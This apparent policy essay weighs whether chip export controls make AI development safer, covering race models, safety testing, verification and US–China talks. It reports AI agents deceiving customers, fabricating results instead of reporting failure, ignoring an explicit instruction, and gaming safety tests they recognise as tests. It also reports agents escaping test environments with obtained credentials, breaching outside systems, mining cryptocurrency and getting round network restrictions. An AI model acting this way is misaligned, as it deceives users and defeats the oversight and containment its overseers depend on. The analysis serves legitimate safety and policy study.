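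Refusal tests check how a model responds to deliberate misuse, but an agent can also do harm when its user means well. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet.

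In one experiment from March 2026, researchers had agents compete for simulated customer contracts. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of the sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Kimi K2. Deception rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds. The results for the American models were similar.

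Another study gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Agents based on both Chinese and American models made up results or fabricated files instead of reporting failure. These two experiments suggest that this kind of deception arises because developers everywhere train agents by rewarding them for finishing the task. They give little reason to think that Chinese agents are worse.

Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, though the report doesn't say whether they too broke an explicit instruction. Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and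 advises developers to set explicit limits. GLM-5.3's results suggest that stating a limit may not be enough to make a model follow it.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A good result for a recent model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result a year earlier, whichever country the model comes from.

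### How far to trust the testers

Most of the unfavourable results come from organisations with some interest in them. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for tighter controls on China.

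CAISI's later findings make it harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, which an agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left out. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, put its name to the K3 results. Irregular, a private company, also found that a Chinese model accepted every offensive task. Anyone with enough chips can download the models and repeat the public tests, though CAISI's sets of harmful requests are private.

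How CAISI ran the models may have affected its safeguard results more than its politics did. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the American models as customers get them, including any classifiers the developer runs alongside the model. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses in its service. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

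This comparison is fair for an American company choosing between Claude and a downloaded copy of GLM, but not as a measure of the two developers' efforts, because it includes only one developer's filters. A researcher could make a fairer comparison by testing Z.ai's service against Anthropic's, and GLM's bare weights against those of an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

### The American incidents of 2026

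The most serious known failures of control in 2026 happened at American companies. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test in an environment it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials and escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August, Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company, and in September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

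OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published safety frameworks, and the Index had given OpenAI and Anthropic its highest grades. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face break-in on human decisions, namely turning down the safeguards and failing to isolate the environment. They also argue that regulators focus too much on how developers release models and too little on how they contain them. A framework for deciding when a model is safe to sell may do little to prevent an accident while employees are still testing it.

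Chinese developers have disclosed two smaller incidents, but no comparable Chinese one is publicly known. In March the developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. In September DeepSeek said that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls in response.

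The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many agents a company runs, how likely each is to cause trouble, and how often the company discloses incidents. Fewer public incidents therefore don't show that Chinese developers control their agents better. Suppose an American developer runs ten times as many agents as a Chinese one, and their agents are equally likely to cause trouble. If the American developer discloses nine in ten incidents and the Chinese developer discloses one in ten, the public will hear of 90 times as many American incidents.

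Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents might go unreported. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers may not encounter such incidents until their models are more capable. Both explanations could be true. Chinese companies have also faced less public scrutiny and fewer whistleblowers than American ones. But a company that discloses little may still test a lot, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all say they test their systems regularly.

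### What scarce computing power could explain

A developer with few chips might cut back on safety tests, but most such tests take little computing power. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones", each limited to 100 million tokens, use at most a billion tokens, which would cost no more than $15,000 at K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. Running a billion tokens through V4-Pro would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that DeepSeek used to train it, assuming that running a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. A thousand tests of this size would add about 1% to the computing power used for training.

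People and equipment cost more, because someone has to build the simulated networks, keep them isolated and read what the agents did, and biological tests need specialists. Z.ai has to pay for this and all its other expenses out of $105 million in revenue. Money is also spread over more developers in China. Jernite and colleagues count 12 Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, compared with six in the United States. Chip controls may make Chinese developers poorer by limiting how many customers they can serve, but the controls didn't create a market with so many competitors.

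Chip scarcity is a better explanation for weak monitoring. A classifier that checks every request and answer uses chips for as long as the service runs. If it adds 5% to the computation for each answer, a company whose chips are all busy can serve about 5% fewer users. An American developer has the same overhead but may have spare chips. The shortage may also have encouraged some Chinese start-ups to publish their weights, and developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. This indirect effect of the controls could well be larger than their effect on test budgets, although Chinese developers also have other reasons to publish.

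A shortage of chips could also affect whether European and Californian rules apply, because a developer with fewer chips may train with fewer operations and so be less likely to reach the thresholds in those rules.

Other differences have little to do with chips. A company needs almost no computing power to write a safety framework or publish the results of tests it has already run. Chinese developers train models to refuse political requests, so they can evidently train refusals when they consider them important. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. American companies with plenty of chips also differ widely in their safety practices. xAI used far more computing power for Grok 3 than DeepSeek did for V3, but the Safety Index gave both companies a D.

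## Whether export controls make AI development safer

Chip controls have little direct effect on how a developer tests its models. They may affect safety more by changing how closely developers race one another and how willing the American and Chinese governments are to agree on limits. Supporters expect a longer American lead to leave more time for safety work, while critics expect the controls to reduce cooperation without slowing the race.

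### The case for controls

The best-known advocate of controls is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose reasons have changed over time. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek released R1, based its case mainly on military power. Amodei argued that if China obtained millions of chips, both China and the United States would soon have AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything, and China might put more of its AI to military use than the United States did. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He did not suggest using that time to build AI more carefully.

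A year later he did. Denying China chips for a few years, wrote Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, would give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building powerful AI with more attention to its risks. This argument needs four premises:

1. Controls slow the development of frontier models in China.
2. American developers therefore have a longer lead than they would otherwise have.
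3. They use some of that lead to make their models safer.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than any cooperation with China that the controls prevent.

People who support export controls only to keep powerful AI away from the Chinese government do not need the premises about safety work and cooperation. Amodei also gives this reason, because he fears that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make an autocracy almost impossible to overthrow. But controls could achieve this goal and still leave American developers just as likely to lose control of their own models.

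Amodei wants AI developers to slow down, but he also wants democracies to keep their lead. In January 2026 he still thought it "fundamentally untenable" to slow the technology substantially. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The same essay urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If American developers take an extra year to work on safety, their lead shrinks by a year unless Chinese developers also lose a year. The plan therefore depends on the controls, or something else, slowing China by about as much as the Americans slow themselves.

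### Whether the controls produce a lead

Anthropic is confident that export controls make AI development safer. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead and wants democracies to share chips among themselves while denying them to adversaries. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the controls with protecting a substantial lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. All three statements come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

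Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues the opposite in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened the controls. Most of the estimates discussed earlier are longer than two or three months and don't show a steady decline. The size of the gap alone also doesn't show what the controls have achieved.

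Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raised another objection, suggesting that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient and so the controls may be speeding China up. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's savings were no larger than expected. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a given model about fourfold each year, and he judged V3 about a factor of two worse than the best American models of the previous year, so it should have cost about an eighth as much to train. He also argued that developers use any savings to train larger models, so the side with more chips stays ahead even after both adopt the same methods. Chinese developers did use their savings to train larger models when they obtained Blackwell chips.

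Amodei's forecasts about chips have held up less well. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. At the $37,500 per chip used earlier, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes to about $25 billion, although newer chips cost less for the same performance, so the true sum may be much smaller. He also expected the future to depend on whether China got "millions of chips". Estimates for China in 2026 range from about 2.8 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, spread across many owners and uses. China got many chips but not parity, and its models trail by months. This does not fit well with the sharp choice Amodei described between a world with one AI power and a world with two.

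Chinese developers also gain from being behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can distil American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and train on the same specialised datasets for less money. ChinaTalk estimates that this help roughly halves China's lag, from 13 to 14 months to six to seven. Chip controls do little to prevent most of these gains.

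If American developers held back every new model for six months of extra tests, a six-month lead over Chinese developers might hardly change, because Chinese developers would also have to learn from American models that were six months older. ChinaTalk also predicts that limits on the computing power American developers may use would reduce the lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. For example, if a developer's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, halving it sets the developer back by less than four months.

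ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. If so, American companies have less excuse for not using their lead to make development safer. Chip controls would still matter, because a Chinese developer with plenty of chips could replace some of the lost help with its own experiments. But the estimates are rough, and delaying releases works only if the unreleased models don't leak. Delaying releases also leaves developers free to build more capable models in private, where the July accidents happened.

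### A model of the race

A lead makes AI safer only if developers would otherwise take fewer precautions to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's s, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

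Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader with safety level s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of a safe victory is then at most about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the fraction of a safe victory's value that the follower loses if the leader wins instead. The follower will stay behind as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is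 at least e.

To put this in months, suppose that full precautions would slow a team by a year. A six-month lead then gives Δ = 0.5, and the risks are as follows:

| Lead | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

Controls that double the lead from three months to six cut the risk from 50% to zero if enmity stays at 0.5. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 50%. While any risk remains, a longer lead lowers it only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Supporters of controls mostly talk about the lead and critics mostly talk about enmity, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which has changed more.

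The calculation changes again if the leader also has a rival at home. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, with e = 1, and one month ahead of another American company, with e = 0.2 because the two dislike each other less. If the leader faced only the Chinese company, it could choose a safety level of 0.5. The American rival limits it to about 0.42 (one twelfth divided by 0.2), and doubling the lead over the Chinese company would not raise that limit. American developers often release similarly capable models within weeks of one another, so this example may be closer to the real situation than a contest between two countries.

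Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. This finding counts against proposals to make AI development more transparent, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and enabling agreements is a main reason for wanting transparency.

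The model also leaves out accidents that happen before the race ends, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nobody in it steals or publishes an AI model, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Safety work in the model only slows a team down, but in practice a company may sell more of an AI model that reliably follows instructions.

The model also has a finish line, but Graylin denies that AI development has one. He expects rivals to copy any advance, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify an AI model for its most sensitive uses, which is longer than most estimates of the US lead. Amodei thinks AI may differ from earlier technologies because each generation can help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. If Amodei is right,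 the months before that point matter far more than Graylin allows, but a leader would also be most tempted to skip precautions during those months.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 spent a lead

American developers slowed down, at least briefly, in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

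In September, after an agent got round network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

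These decisions required sacrifices from the companies, and they show that the claim that competition makes any pause impossible is wrong. They fit less well with the idea that a lead gives companies room to pause. The companies acted after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and their lead over China had not recently grown. In July, Kimi K3 had made that lead look smaller than ever, and some commentators thought it had disappeared.

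The August pause also lasted just two weeks, about 6% to 12% of a lead of four to eight months, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in the same month, although it had no lead over the American developers. Delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, but a company evidently doesn't have to be ahead to accept a two-week delay for safety. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September and the shelved release were larger sacrifices, and a company with no lead might have found them harder to accept.

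Anthropic's revised safety framework provides some support for the premise. It makes a pause depend on a significant lead over competitors, so a longer lead could in principle result in more caution. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. However, that commercial lead is mostly over OpenAI and Google, and chip controls on China do not lengthen it.

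More time would probably be useful if developers took it. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now worry about, but that one or two extra years would now greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time to improve day-to-day operations, work on models' values, research what happens inside them, and test them for longer. These steps seem sensible, but the export rules don't require them, and a company could instead use a longer lead to build a larger model.

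Even people who share Amodei's worries doubt that companies will use a lead to make AI safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but criticizes Amodei for committing to race on the grounds that others will go ahead anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an industry should police itself when the company proposing the rules is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei does ask governments to make some of his proposals binding. Until they do, the companies with the lead decide whether to use it for safety.

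### The case against controls

Critics of the controls can also state their argument as premises:

1. Controls speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that foreigners cannot influence.
2. They make each side treat safety measures as concessions to the other.
3. They cut the contacts through which safety methods spread.
4. These harms will outlast an American lead of a few months.

Graylin expects the two chip industries to separate, leaving China less dependent on the United States and Washington with less bargaining power. He concedes that controls have held back companies such as Huawei and SMIC in the short term and could buy time in a war. But American influence over China's chip supply is hard to preserve under any policy. Withholding the chips gives up the threat of withholding them later, while selling them lets China use them as it prepares for sales to stop. By late 2026 Beijing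 was limiting imports of the H200, so lifting the controls would probably not restore much of the lost influence.

Chinese commentators have made the point about concessions in their replies to Amodei. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reports comments they gave to Global Times. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, calls it contradictory to ask China to help slow AI down while trying to "widen America's lead significantly", in Amodei's words. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, complains that Amodei puts safety, national security and commercial interests into the same framework. Sputnik and Global Times are Russian and Chinese state media, and they had no reason to look for a Chinese researcher who agreed with Amodei. Still, it is reasonable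 to be suspicious of safety proposals from someone who says openly that he wants to slow your industry down.

Chinese officials do not seem to regard all safety measures as concessions, though. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework warns about deceptive agents, and no foreign government had to request those warnings. The suspicion is more likely to affect joint commitments, especially any that would preserve the United States' current lead.

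American politicians have also treated safety rules as an advantage for China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, replies that leads don't last long enough to justify the sacrifice, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Scores on popular tests exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed, but a lag of a few months still supports his conclusion.

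Abiri's argument counts against deregulation, but not necessarily against export controls. Amodei wants both the controls and stricter rules for American developers. In practice, however, the fear of China that makes controls popular can also turn people against safety rules. Graylin rejects the idea that China would gain from American rules, because China regulates its own AI industry heavily. But China's pre-release reviews mostly concern content, so they provide little evidence of how much tests for dangerous capabilities would burden developers.

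Graylin also thinks Washington is wrong to see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He compares it to a stag hunt instead. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag that feeds each of them for a month. A hunter who goes after hares gets a week's food whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, a hunter does better on average by going after the stag if he thinks the chance of the other joining him is above one in four, so cooperation needs some trust but not much.

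In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, the United States hunts the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares (practical uses of AI in factories and hospitals). A lone stag hunter goes hungry, but Amodei would dispute that the same is true of superintelligence, since a country that built it alone and kept control of it might gain enormously. If leaders believe that, they are not in a stag hunt, and better communication won't persuade them to wait. Graylin thinks the national security side of the contest is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Those rewards and punishments encourage cooperation only if neither side expects to win so completely that there are no further rounds.

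Graylin writes that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening". This seems plausible for researchers and companies, who need visas, meetings and some confidence that a foreign colleague isn't collecting secrets. It is less convincing for governments. According to NDTV, the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in 2024, when the controls had already been in force for more than a year. Researchers also share safety methods in published papers, which export controls mostly don't restrict.

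### The talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to talk more about AI. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. In November, Amodei welcomed the incident channel but asked Washington not to relax export controls.

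An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If escaped AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and an early call could prevent retaliation. The call would not require either side to slow down, reveal its best models or let in inspectors. The channel is compatible with chip controls, but it falls far short of the global coordination that Amodei wants.

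The two sides met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on rented chips and the day the rule took effect. Beijing has broken off talks over lesser grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen meeting is therefore evidence against the claim that chip controls make dialogue impossible, but it doesn't show that the dialogue was as frank or as broad as it would have been without the new rule.

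Reports that the governments have agreed on "minimum guardrails" warrant caution. In September their accounts differed even on what to call the dialogue, so a phrase from one side, or from an unnamed official, is not yet a commitment by both. A real guardrail would need matching texts that specify which systems it covers, what developers must do, and how the other government would detect violations. Both governments have another chance to publish such a text at the G20 summit that the United States is due to host in December.

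Chip controls will also have to compete with other issues in negotiations between the US and China. According to NDTV, Beijing has guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, in return for lower tariffs. Washington has so far held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, partly because it fears that China will restrict those supplies again. If Washington bargains over chip controls along with minerals and tariffs, it may give up the controls in return for something unrelated to safety.

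So far the controls seem to have reduced cooperation less than their critics feared, mainly because there was little of it to lose. They have also improved safety less than their supporters hoped. Both judgements could change if the governments come close to an agreement that limits what developers may train.

### Counting chips under an agreement

Such an agreement would need verification, and chip controls affect how difficult that is. The simplest example is a limit on the size of training runs. To check it, each side would want to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, and what they are being used for.

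Washington could count China's AI chips more easily if Chinese developers bought them openly from Nvidia, because there would be sales records and the chips could transmit their location. Chips made by SMIC for Huawei leave no such records abroad. But relying on American chips would give only the United States this ability to monitor the other side. Given its worries about the H20, Beijing would be unlikely to accept them as a neutral means of monitoring.

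Smuggled chips are harder to verify than legal imports or Chinese-made chips because nobody has a reliable count of them. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 3,600 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in three months, and the difference between the estimates is more than 300 times that number. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 37,000 H100s for three months. Many smuggled chips are probably in sites too small for such a run, but an inspector could not rely on that.

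The November rule could make this harder or easier. Data centres in Malaysia leave records with landlords, power companies and American suppliers. If the rule pushes Chinese developers to move their training back to China, outsiders will see less of it. But if its reporting requirements improve the records of American chips abroad, those records could be a starting point for counting the chips under an agreement.

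Shared hardware also lets outside researchers check which chips a model was trained on. In the fingerprint study, DePue could do this for DeepSeek because anyone can rent a B300. Outside researchers could not run that test on a model trained on chips that foreigners can't obtain. But the test works only after training is over, which is too late to stop a dangerous run.

Some checks on AI development don't depend on who made the chips. A training run of 10^27 operations in three months would take about 370,000 H100s, which draw roughly 500 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with access to data on the electricity grid. Less efficient Chinese chips would draw more power for the same work, which would make the site easier to notice. But electricity use can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving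 an old one.

Checking how a developer trains its models requires someone inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, could do this whatever chips the developer uses. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators. Neither government has offered to let the other's experts into its leading laboratories, and each would worry that they were there to copy the methods.
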